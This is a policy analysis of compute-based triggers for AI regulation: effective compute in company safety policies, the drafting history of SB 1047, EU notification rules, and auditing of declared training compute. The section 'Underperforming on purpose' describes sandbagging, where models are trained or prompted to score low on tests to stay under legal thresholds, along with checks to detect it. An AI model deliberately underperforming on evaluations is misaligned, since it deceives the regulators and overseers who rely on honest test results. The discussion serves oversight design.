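At those rates, the policies' time limits would usually have required a test before their effective-compute triggers did. Anthropic's original policy had a three-month limit, while its compute trigger would have taken nearly five months to reach. Its 2024 policy had a six-month limit and a trigger that would have taken almost seven months. That estimate uses the second column of figures because the new definition excluded post-training. Google DeepMind's three-month limit would have come well before its sixfold compute trigger.

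Real models don't improve this smoothly. A company may spend a year on small updates and then train a new generation with ten times the effective compute, in which case the multiplier would require tests during the training run. The trigger therefore mainly protected against sudden jumps. Anthropic lost that protection when it dropped the multiplier, but it still reports at least every six months.

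### From a schedule to a legal duty

These policies are reasonable evidence that a developer can compare a new model with its own predecessor, at least for pre-training. The same staff can run the same tests on both models, and they know exactly how they trained the baseline. Heim and Koessler had this situation in mind when they suggested that effective compute suits internal use by companies.

A law cannot rely only on comparing a new model with the developer's last tested one. Suppose a rule requires testing when a new model has at least four times the effective compute of the last tested model. Firm A last tested a weak model, and its new one has five times the effective compute. Firm B last tested a much stronger model, and its new one has three times the effective compute. Firm A has to test and Firm B does not, though Firm B's new model may be far more capable. This is sensible for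 a testing schedule, because Firm B has already tested a model nearly as strong, but it would be a bad way to decide which firm has legal duties.

A regulator could try to turn the ratios into an absolute figure by choosing a common reference model and multiplying all the later increases together, but the errors would multiply too. If each of four fourfold increases could be off by 25 percent, the total increase of 256 times could be off by a factor of about 2.4.

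Two companies could calculate different figures for the same model, and even Anthropic's own two definitions can disagree. If a model gains a factor of 3 from pre-training and a factor of 5 from reasoning training, its effective compute has grown 15 times under the 2023 definition, which included improvements in fine-tuning, and Anthropic would have to test it. Under the 2024 definition, it has grown only 3 times, so Anthropic could wait for the six-month limit.

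Outsiders could not have checked either result from what Anthropic agreed to disclose. The 2024 policy provided for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. Under the current policy, outside reviewers of some Risk Reports see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements. But they may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, so the public could not recalculate a multiplier from their reviews.

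The developers also risked little by using an inaccurate figure. If Anthropic measured a 3.8-fold increase when the true one was 4.2-fold, it would test a little late, but the calendar limit would soon require the test anyway. The company could also change its definition if it disliked it. A developer facing fines would have a reason to prefer the lowest figure it could defend, and these policies provide no evidence of what would happen in that case.

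### Tax and bank capital

Defenders of effective compute can answer that governments already base large legal obligations on figures that firms calculate themselves. A multinational company sets the prices that its subsidiaries charge one another, and those prices affect how much tax it pays in each country. Large banks may use their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default to calculate how much capital they must hold. Regulators can't observe either figure directly, and both involve a lot of judgement.

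Both systems add conditions. Tax law generally requires the prices to match what unrelated companies would have agreed. The company has to keep records that justify its prices, and the tax authority can substitute its own price and impose a penalty. For banks, the international Basel standards require a bank to get its supervisor's approval before relying on its own method. The bank must also use the same estimates in its own business, such as when approving loans, and compare them with actual defaults. Supervisors found that banks' models gave very different results for similar assets, so the 2017 reforms barred banks from using their own models to reduce their total risk-weighted assets, which capital requirements are based on, below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give.

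A law on effective compute could copy some of this. A regulator could approve the baseline and the test protocol in advance. It could also require developers to report the same multiplier they use to plan training runs and schedule safety tests, so that a company reporting a low figure would have to use it internally.

Bank supervisors' practice of checking estimates against real outcomes is much harder to copy. A borrower defaults or repays, and after enough loans a supervisor can see whether the bank's estimates were too optimistic. But nobody trains a model with the 2024 recipe to match a 2026 model, so nobody observes how many operations that would take. A regulator could compare a developer's forecast with the finished model's test scores, but that would not test the baseline curve. Tax authorities can look to market prices between unrelated companies, whereas independent measurements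 of a multiplier would exist only if someone paid other laboratories to make them.

A floor on the effective compute a developer can claim is easier to imagine. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and reports a multiplier of 1.5, for an effective compute of 6 × 10^25. The regulator's standard multiplier for that year is 4, which gives 1.6 × 10^26. If the floor were 72.5 percent of the regulator's figure, the developer would have to use at least 1.16 × 10^26, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover the model. But the regulator would have to publish a standard multiplier each year, and the available estimates range from about 2.5 to 60 times a year.

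## Legal certainty and the equivalent-performance clause in California's SB 1047

If a company gets a multiplier wrong in its own safety policy, it tests a model a little late. The same mistake under a statute could bring a penalty, so a legal trigger has to meet a stricter standard. Developers must be able to find out before training whether the law will apply to them, and a court must be able to decide afterwards whether it did. A raw operation count meets both requirements reasonably well. It is harder to say how well a performance test would meet them, since courts have rarely, if ever, had to apply one to an AI model. The best evidence is the drafting of SB 1047, which had an equivalent-performance clause for its first four months.

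### Rules and standards

Lawyers describe this as a choice between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, gave an influential account in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature has set the limit and the court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because the court also has to decide what counts as excessive.

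According to Kaplow, a rule takes more work to write than a standard because officials have to decide its content before any case arises. A standard takes more work to apply because people have to predict what a court would decide, and courts have to settle the content afterwards. So a rule is worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, and a standard takes less work overall when cases are rare and differ a lot.

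Large training runs are rare, so on Kaplow's frequency argument a standard would be defensible here if developers could get useful predictions from their lawyers. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 17 new models above 10^26 operations in 2026, and the developers of these models can afford lawyers. A lawyer can tell a driver roughly what speed a court would call excessive, but nobody can yet give a developer similar advice about equivalent performance, because the answer depends on a multiplier that changes by a factor of 2.7 with the choice of Llama family.

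Kaplow also points out that rules can be complicated. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a simple rule. An effective-compute threshold with an official baseline recipe, a fixed list of benchmarks and a written test protocol would be a complicated one. An equivalent-performance clause that names none of these is a standard. The debate over SB 1047 was mostly about the simple rule and the standard, and hardly anyone proposed the complicated rule.

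### The definition in each version

According to BillSponsor's record, *California Senate Bill 1047*, legislators amended the bill ten times between its introduction in February 2024 and its final passage in August. The definition of a covered model changed as follows.

| Version (2024) | Operation count | Performance test | Compute cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February, as introduced | More than 10^26 "in 2024" | Similar expected performance on common benchmarks | No condition |
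| 20 March | More than 10^26 "in 2024" | Similar or greater expected performance than a model trained with more than 10^26 in 2024 | No condition |
| 16 April to 16 May | More than 10^26, with no date | As in March | No condition |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 | None | More than $100 million at the time of training |
| Committee amendments of 18 June | More than 10^26 until 2027, then a number set by a new state office | None | More than $100 million at the start of training |
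| Final text | The same, with the number set by the Government Operations Agency | None | The same |

Senator Wiener's first draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also covered a model that fell below the bar on one benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". This would have stopped a developer from avoiding the rules because of one low score. The draft left the question of performance to "industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations".

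Both provisions were gone by 16 April, when the Senate amended the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The new clause made the comparison clearer by using a model trained in 2024, but it no longer specified who would choose the benchmarks, referring only to those "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models".

### What happened to "in 2024"

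Accounts of the bill seem to disagree about whether the performance clause refers to 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded, in a footnote to its analysis for the 2 April hearing, that Wiener had agreed to remove "in 2024" from the definition. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes the clause as a comparison with 2024 models.

Both are right, because the date appeared in two places. The footnote concerns paragraph (f)(1), the raw operation count. The performance clause was in paragraph (f)(2), which kept its date until June.

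Removing the date from the raw compute threshold corrected a mistake. The bill as introduced covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", a phrase that a law firm's summary on JD Supra repeated without comment. The committee explained that the date was left over from earlier amendments. Read literally, the threshold would not have covered a model trained in 2026 with 3 × 10^26 operations, and its developer could have argued that the law applied only if the model performed like those of 2024.

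The 2024 date in the performance clause affected which models the clause covered. Suppose methods have improved threefold a year since 2024, and a developer in 2027 trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and an ordinary recipe for that year. With the date, the new model is compared with a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. An ordinary developer in 2027 could match that model with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, so the new model is well above the threshold. Without the date, the natural comparison is with other 2027 models. An ordinary 2027 model trained with 10^26 operations would have five times the new model's compute and should perform better, so the new model would be exempt.

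| Year of training | Bar without the date, in effective operations (2024 recipe) | Raw operations an ordinary developer needs to reach it | Bar with "in 2024", in effective operations | Raw operations an ordinary developer needs to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2025 | 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 9 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
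| 2027 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The 2024 date in the equivalent-performance clause fixes the required performance at that year's level, so the clause reaches smaller training runs each year as training methods improve. Without the date, the required performance would rise every year, and the clause would add only developers whose training methods were better than their contemporaries'.

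A clause without a reference year would also have been harder to interpret. A court could have compared the new model with models from the same year, or with any model ever trained above the compute threshold, including a poor one from years earlier.

### What a developer could have known before training

Under the April wording, a court would have judged the training run rather than the finished model, using roughly the multiplier a reasonable person would have forecast.

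Suppose two developers each train a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026. The first uses an ordinary recipe with an expected multiplier of 9, which gives 1.35 × 10^26 effective operations. The run goes badly and the model is weak, but the wording of the clause still covers it. The second developer reasonably expects a multiplier of only 4, which gives 6 × 10^25 effective operations. Under the same wording, this model is exempt even though the true multiplier is 10 and the model is strong.

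Judging developers by what they could have expected is fair to them, but it leaves out unexpectedly capable models, which are probably the ones a safety regulator most wants to know about. A judge who has seen such a model's scores might also find it hard to believe that nobody expected them.

The clause left other questions open:

- Its wording did not settle whether a reasonable person would know about the developer's secret improvements. An outside expert who did not know about them would forecast a lower multiplier than the developer's own engineers.
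- "Similar" had no margin. Most people would call two models one point apart similar, but on a nearly saturated test one point can stand for a large difference in training compute.
- The 2024 reference model was probably hypothetical, so the parties to a lawsuit would have needed experts to reconstruct one.

A developer that misread the clause could have faced large penalties. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the Attorney General could recover up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $70 million of computation, that is up to $7 million, then $21 million. American courts can strike down a law so vague that people have to guess at its meaning. They are more lenient about economic regulation with civil penalties than about criminal law, so the clause might well have survived a challenge,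 but a developer planning a training run could still have been unsure whether it applied.

Companies that rent out chips would have had less information than developers for judging whether a model was covered. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to check a customer's identity and intentions whenever the customer used enough computation to train a covered model. Under a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, a cluster at the bill's minimum size of 10^20 operations a second would need about 11.6 days at full speed, which an operator can easily recognise. Under the performance clause, if training became three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could train a covered model in about 31 hours in 2026 and 10 hours in 2027. The operator would have had no way of knowing whether a customer's training recipe was efficient enough to do this.

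### The exemption that reduced the uncertainty

Some of this mattered less because of the limited duty exemption, which let weaker models rely on the safety results of stronger ones. Under the April text, a developer could claim the exemption before training. The comparison had to be with another exempt model, or with a model the bill didn't cover that plainly lacked dangerous abilities. The developer had to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability.

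The bill would also have treated a developer that made a good-faith mistake in its forecast as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. An honest forecast that proved wrong would not have been a crime, because perjury requires a knowing falsehood.

A developer unsure whether the performance clause covered its model could therefore have treated the model as covered, claimed the exemption and avoided most of the duties. This worked for developers behind the frontier, who could point to a stronger exempt model, but not for those close to it. The comparison also depended on "relevant" benchmarks that the bill did not list. The protection for honest mistakes applied only to the exemption, so a developer who wrongly thought its model was outside the law could not rely on it.

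### The June rewrite

The dated clause had been public for about two months when the Senate passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. By then, the Senate committee had asked who would choose the benchmarks, Ball and Chilson had objected to the clause's effect on small companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition expected the thresholds to be obsolete within a year. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports another concern, that the clause would cover smaller models over time.

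That last objection would also apply to a precise effective-compute threshold, so it has little to do with vagueness. Either rule would have reached smaller models as the compute needed for a given level of capability fell. A better-drafted clause might have resolved the committee's complaint and still lost the votes of legislators who wanted to exempt small developers.

On 5 June, Wiener's amendments replaced the equivalent-performance clause. The new text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing.

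Mowshowitz, the clause's most persistent defender, thought the change of "or" to "and" had made the operation count irrelevant. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips, and he expected newer chips to lower the cost further. At $70 million, a developer could use 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. If prices halve every two years, as they roughly have, that figure would be about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026.

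He was less worried about the practical effect, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, and a developer who spent only that much could have claimed the exemption anyway by pointing to a bigger model.

The cost condition was easier to apply than the performance clause, but it was not entirely precise. Clark's two estimates put the cost of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $84 million and $132 million, and the developer had to assess the average price reasonably. The text of 5 June used prices "at the time of training", which could change during a run of several months. Versions from later in June onward used prices at the start of training, so a developer could tell beforehand whether a model met the condition.

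### A power to change the count, and the veto

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the next important changes. Its June analysis described a new Frontier Model Division that could update the operation count every year from 2027, so that the definition would follow technical developments and apply to the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. The committee also removed the limited duty exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047* regretted the removal, arguing that it made the bill more costly without improving safety.

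The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) instead gave the Government Operations Agency the power to change the compute threshold, which stayed at 10^26 operations until the agency issued a regulation.

The agency could have lowered the count as methods improved, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million condition. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, a model trained with fewer than 1.4 × 10^26 operations would have cost too little to be covered, whatever the count. The agency could usefully have raised the count, but lowering it would have had no effect unless computation became more expensive. It could not have covered a 2027 model that matched the 2024 reference with 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

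The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting to the use of model size as a trigger in general. The performance clause had been out of the bill for almost four months, so neither the veto nor any court decision is evidence for or against it.

### SB 53

SB 53, which replaced SB 1047 in 2025, did not revive the equivalent-performance clause. It defines a frontier model solely by the number of operations used to train it. Legislators evidently saw the gap, since they acknowledge in the statute's opening findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need further legislation.

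The April 2024 clause would also do poorly under the Department of Technology's criteria for recommending changes, which favour definitions that developers can apply before training. An effective-compute rule with a published method might do better, but the criteria also favour simple definitions.

### Notification in the EU

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice period can therefore begin before training ends, or even before it starts. According to the preamble, this is workable for an operation count because developers have to plan large training runs and allocate the computation in advance.

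Since the threshold of 10^25 operations is only a presumption, a developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model as good as the leading ones arguably also has to notify. On that reading, EU law sets a general standard and adds a numerical rule to it. In practice, developers and officials concentrate on the count because Article 52(1) gives them no workable way to tell when a model trained with less compute matches the leading ones.

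Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer should estimate the total computation of a large pre-training run before it starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks. It may base the estimate on the hardware or the model's design, using any method it judges accurate to within 30 percent, and should be able to reconstruct its assumptions.

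For example, a developer plans to use 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 35 percent of that on average. The estimate is

10,000 × 2.59 million seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 9.1 × 10^24

which is just below the threshold. With a 30 percent margin the true figure could be anything from 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. The developer need not notify yet, but if it extends the run or adds a long stage of reinforcement learning, the two weeks begin when it learns that the total will pass 10^25.

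The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a developer who followed them and kept its calculations would have a good defense against a fine, because the Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Could effective compute meet these duties?

A developer could meet the two-week deadline, because it runs from when the developer knows its effective-compute figure. But if the multiplier comes from the finished model's scores, the deadline starts months after the model became worth stealing. The developer could also put off the tests and truthfully say that it did not know the figure.

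A forecast would settle the timing but be less accurate. With a raw-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a 30 percent margin of error, a developer can't be sure which side of the threshold it is on if its estimate falls between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, a range of a little under twofold. If the threshold were instead 10^25 effective operations, and the multiplier could also be wrong by a factor of 2 either way, the uncertain range would run from 3.8 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25, more than sevenfold. Many of the developers near the threshold would fall within that range.

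Regulators could accept this uncertainty if its consequences were mild. Under a duty to notify, for instance, developers unsure whether the rule covered them could file a form, and over-reporting would do little harm. The uncertainty would be much harder to defend for duties that are expensive or carry fines.

A performance measure has the advantage that a court can have the finished model retested years later, if someone has kept a copy. The operation count can only come from records of the training run.

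### Drafting that would cure the vagueness

A legislature that still wanted an equivalent-performance clause could remove much of the uncertainty that SB 1047 left, most usefully by comparing new models with a real one. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024 and published its parameters, so any laboratory can run it. If a statute covered every model that outperformed it, officials could run the reference model on each new benchmark, and nobody would need to reconstruct a hypothetical model or estimate how it would have scored.

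Comparing a model with the reference would also require less precision than calculating a compute multiplier. A model that scores 85 where the reference scores 40 would clearly be covered, whatever the shape of the baseline curve. Only models that score close to the reference would be in doubt, and a stated threshold, such as "at least equal on the average of the listed tests", would settle most of those cases.

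The statute should then say who chooses the tests. Each autumn, a state office could publish the benchmark list and testing conditions for all runs that start in the following calendar year. A developer that began training in March 2027 would know that tests added in 2028 could not change its status. The disadvantage is that a list fixed for a year gives developers time to prepare for it.

A clause about expected performance also has to specify whose expectation counts and when it is judged. It could use the developer's own forecast at the start of training, based on the test runs the developer already uses for planning. If the finished model did better than forecast, the developer would have 30 days to report it and comply, much as in SB 1047's provision for honest mistakes. The model might have no special protection throughout training and those 30 days. A forecast clause would therefore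 suit duties that apply at release, such as publishing a safety report, better than duties to guard the model against theft.

For the few developers still unsure, the state office could give a binding answer in advance. The Internal Revenue Service does this for American taxpayers, who can describe a planned transaction and ask how the tax law will apply to it. The developer would submit its planned run, its small-scale test results and its forecast, and the office would have perhaps 60 days to reply. With a few dozen large runs a year, the caseload would be manageable, and Kaplow's point about rare events supports this approach. But the office would need staff who can evaluate an unpublished training recipe, and the developer would have to trust them with it.

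## Auditing and gaming the two measures

Better drafting helps honest developers find out whether a law applies to them, but it does much less to stop a developer from reporting a false figure or arranging its training to keep the true figure low. The raw FLOP count is fairly hard to falsify by a large factor, but a developer can legally lower it by training differently. If testers measure effective compute on the finished model, a developer can lower the true figure only by making a weaker model, but it can make a strong model look weak in the test.

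### Two estimates of the raw count

An auditor can estimate raw training compute from the hardware or from the model. In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for each. The hardware formula is

C = chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. The model formula is the approximation from the first section, six times the parameters times the training tokens.

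Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The model formula gives 1.02 × 10^25 operations. The developer's records show 10,000 chips running for 40 days, with a rated speed of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 30 percent. The hardware formula then gives

10,000 × 3.46 million seconds × 10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

The estimates differ by about 2 percent.

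Suppose another developer trains a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens, and its records show the same chips running for 52 days. The model formula gives 9.0 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, and the hardware formula gives 1.35 × 10^25, which is above it. The chips may have spent the extra time generating the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which the model formula misses if the developer enters only the tokens the model learned from. They may have run failed experiments, which the EU doesn't count. Or the developer may have left out some of its training data. The auditor has to find out which, because the model's legal status depends on the answer.

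The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11. An auditor who counted only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the computation.

The gap between the two estimates is ordinarily much smaller. It averaged a factor of 1.4 across 23 models with enough published detail, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps of up to 2. Two honest estimates at opposite ends of the Commission's 30 percent margin could differ by a factor of almost 1.9, so a gap of 1.4 is not a sign of cheating.

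Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures, and would use the geometric mean of the two to decide whether a model is over the threshold. Their annex specifies the harmonic mean instead, which is slightly lower. In the second example the geometric mean is 1.1 × 10^25, so the law would cover the model. But averaging is a poor way to resolve the difference between the figures, because the right total depends on what caused it. All of the extra computation should count if it was reinforcement learning, and none of it should if it was failed experiments.

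If only one method could be used, the hardware estimate would be preferable. It requires only the number of chips, their running times and their utilisation, which developers guard less closely than a model's design and the size of its dataset. But hardware records can't separate two jobs that share a chip, and they leave out computation on another company's machines.

### What goes into the count

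The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will base enforcement on its guidelines. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which covers computation that updates the model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
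| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including rejected samples | No, if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No | No, if the teacher stays fixed |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | No | No |
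| Combining several trained models | Yes, the training of all the combined parameters | Usually each model's own training once, but only the largest model's if they become parts of a mixture of experts |

The clearest disagreement is over synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues object that nobody can work out the rejection rate from the finished dataset, and that a company that buys its data would report less compute than one that makes the same data itself. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble supports the Commission's position. An auditor applying the Commission's rule would need the generation logs. A developer could also avoid counting this compute by publishing the dataset, but competitors could then use it.

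The last row matters if a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25 operations by default, although the ten models used 10^26 in total. They concede that developers could hide operations this way, and they would change the rule if that happened.

They also suggest that developers need not track techniques in detail if together they use less than 20 percent of the total compute, unless the regulator asks. That would save paperwork, but it could have exempted R1-Zero's reasoning training, which greatly improved the model's mathematics and used about 17 percent of its total compute. The Commission's rule requires the developer to include it.

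Number formats leave some room for gaming too. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues mostly agree, but for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions, they suggest the constant in the model formula might fall from 6 to 0.16. They derive the lower figure from energy use, but an addition that uses little energy is still an operation, so the true reduction is probably no more than half. A regulator who accepted 0.16 would let a developer cut its count about 38-fold by switching to BitNet.

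### Checking a declared count

Erben and colleagues propose four main checks on what developers report. The first is the dual report. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold between its two estimates as evidence of a breach, and the regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity used in training. All these figures come from the developer, so a company that falsified its chip records, token counts and energy figures consistently could pass this check.

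Records from cloud companies are independent of the developer, unless it owns the data centre or the two firms are closely linked. They show only the maximum compute a run could have used. In the second example, 10,000 chips running for 52 days could have done 4.5 × 10^25 operations at full speed. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20 and 60 percent, so the cloud company could only estimate that the run used between 9 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the EU's legal power to demand such records is unclear. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could volunteer the records as proof.

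Whistleblowers can reveal coordinated false reporting that does not show up in the records. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues want protected reporting channels for employees of both cloud companies and AI developers. Falsifying the count for a large run would probably require many people to stay silent, since engineers, data-centre staff and accountants all see part of the run.

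The remaining check is to investigate models that perform too well for their declared compute. A regulator can use scaling laws to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a given model's scores. If a developer declares 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that performs like others trained with 8 × 10^25, the declaration may be false. But the developer may also have distilled the model from a stronger one or found a better training recipe, and neither would make the declaration wrong.

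This check is too coarse to catch small lies, since Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It would also flag many honest developers, probably including DeepSeek. The ratio that triggers the review is a rough efficiency multiplier, measured against typical models of the time. So a regulator with a raw threshold needs some of the skills that effective compute requires, but an error leads only to an unnecessary inquiry.

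Finding undeclared training runs requires other methods. The law could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Chips that log their own activity for inspectors would be more reliable, but the technology is not ready.

### Lowering the count legally

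In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that give a developer more capability than one would expect from the raw count. Pistillo also co-wrote the lawyers' case for the raw count. The two wrote the paper while Executive Order 14110 was in force, so their US proposals concern the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Technique | Training compute it can save | Proposed remedy |
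| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | None, but a law may not count it | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Distillation and other reuse of trained models | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model whenever the teacher is above the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25 in the US, and to a tenth of that in the EU |
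| More computation per answer | About 100 times, and 1,000 to 10,000 times for mathematics and coding | Add the equivalent training compute to the count |

Later legislation has mostly closed the fine-tuning loophole, since California and the EU count any amount of fine-tuning, and adopting a 15 percent minimum now would weaken both laws. The 15 percent figure comes from a scaling law in which 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's loss by about 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement a test would reliably show. But loss doesn't always reflect gains from post-training, and a 15 percent minimum would probably have excluded the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1-high.

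Distillation is the most serious gap in the EU, because the Commission explicitly leaves the teacher's training out of the student's compute count. A company could therefore avoid the threshold through a scheme described by the law firm Fenwick, in which it sells only the student of a large teacher. In California such a company would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it would owe no report on the student. Covering every student of a large teacher would be too broad, because it would include small, weak models that run on a phone. The tenfold lower threshold also only roughly matches the compute that distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a model distilled with 50 times less compute than its teacher, and an experiment in which the best distilled models needed only 60 percent less than models trained from scratch.

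Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger one, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. The EU's cumulative count includes training before and after the expansion but doesn't adjust for the compute saved. At the top of the estimated range of savings, a developer could use 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train a model that would otherwise take 10^25.

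Raising the training count when a model uses more compute per answer is the hardest remedy to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that normally uses 10^11 per answer. If the developer raised the operations per answer to 10^15, Pistillo and Villalobos would multiply the training count by 100, to 10^26. They call the increase per answer a thousandfold, but it is ten-thousandfold. A bigger problem is that users often choose how long a model works on an answer, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it for as long as they like, so the developer may have no single figure to report.

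Lowering the threshold tenfold for a distilled model has the same effect as multiplying its FLOP count by ten. The remedies for distillation, expansion and longer answers all work this way, so they turn the raw count into a crude form of effective compute with a fixed multiplier for each technique. Auditors would also have to learn which techniques a developer used, even though the hardware estimate was attractive partly because it kept such details private.

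### What an auditor of effective compute needs

The extra audit work depends on where the multiplier comes from. If it comes from the finished model's scores, the raw count cancels out (see the first section). A developer that hides half of its operations doubles its apparent multiplier and has the same effective compute. The auditor can then ignore the training records, but needs the baseline curve, a written test protocol, and proof that the tested model is the one the developer uses or sells. Erben and colleagues warn that these models may differ. The Commission already has the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, so in the EU access to the model should be a smaller obstacle than the measurement.

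If the multiplier comes from small trial runs before training, the auditor has to check it and the raw FLOP count separately. Repeating the trial runs requires the developer's architecture, training settings and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

A developer near the threshold gains by claiming a low multiplier. Suppose it uses 3 × 10^25 operations and the correct multiplier is 5, which gives an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^26. If it can defend a multiplier of 3, its reported effective compute is 9 × 10^25, which falls below an American threshold of 10^26.

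A company can lower its reported effective compute without openly cheating. It can tune the baseline as well as possible, so that the baseline needs fewer operations to match the new model. Researchers who publish a new method have the opposite incentive, because a weak baseline makes their improvement look larger. An auditor could therefore compare the multiplier a company reports to the regulator with the gains it announces to customers and investors. A company could also ask for test conditions that lower its model's score, such as a token limit like the one that hurt DeepSeek-R1 in Hobbhahn and colleagues' ranking.

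### Underperforming on purpose

A developer can also train or prompt a model to do badly on particular tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 paper showing that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations, and give this as a reason to prefer the operation count to benchmarks.

A small drop in a benchmark score can greatly reduce a model's effective compute. At Ho and colleagues' average estimate of k, a fall from 80 to 78 percent on WinoGrande would halve it, and a fall to 73 percent would cut it tenfold. Two points is less than the typical random error that Hobbhahn and colleagues assumed when they tested their own ranking, so an auditor looking at one test could not tell a deliberate two-point drop from an unlucky run. Averaging many tests would reduce the noise, but the developer could lower all the scores a little.

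Some checks would make it riskier for a developer to score low on purpose. Customers want a strong model, so companies have a reason to advertise high scores, and one that scored 73 percent in the official test but advertised 80 percent would have to explain the difference. Regulators could retest a released model without telling the developer which questions they will use. With access to the parameters, auditors could train the model briefly on the subject of the test and see whether its scores rise more than such a short run should allow. Checks that depend on release would not work for a model that a company uses only in-house, and a developer could attribute a later rise in scores to new post-training.

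### Public baselines

Developers would have less influence over the multiplier if everyone used the same public baseline. A public institute could train models of several sizes with a fixed 2024 recipe, publish the parameters and data, and run the models on each new test. At Heim and Koessler's prices, runs of 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations would cost about $7.8 million in chips, nearly all of it for the largest. Tuning the recipe properly would add to that. Erben and colleagues raise a similar idea when they ask whether regulators could fund their own ablation studies, which remove one component of a recipe to see how much it contributed. They say that gathering evidence on efficiency at the frontier by experiment is prohibitively expensive.

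The published models would stop a developer from choosing its own baseline, and other laboratories could repeat the comparison. But the institute would have to extend the curve tenfold to reach the American threshold, and choose the training data without knowing what the leading companies used in 2024. A shared baseline would not prevent sandbagging, which falsifies only the new model's score.

### How far each figure can fall

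The table shows how far a developer could lower each figure. The entries for effective compute assume that its multiplier comes from test scores.

| Method | Raw count | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable but honest estimate | About 1.3 times | About 2.7 times, from the choice of baseline model family |
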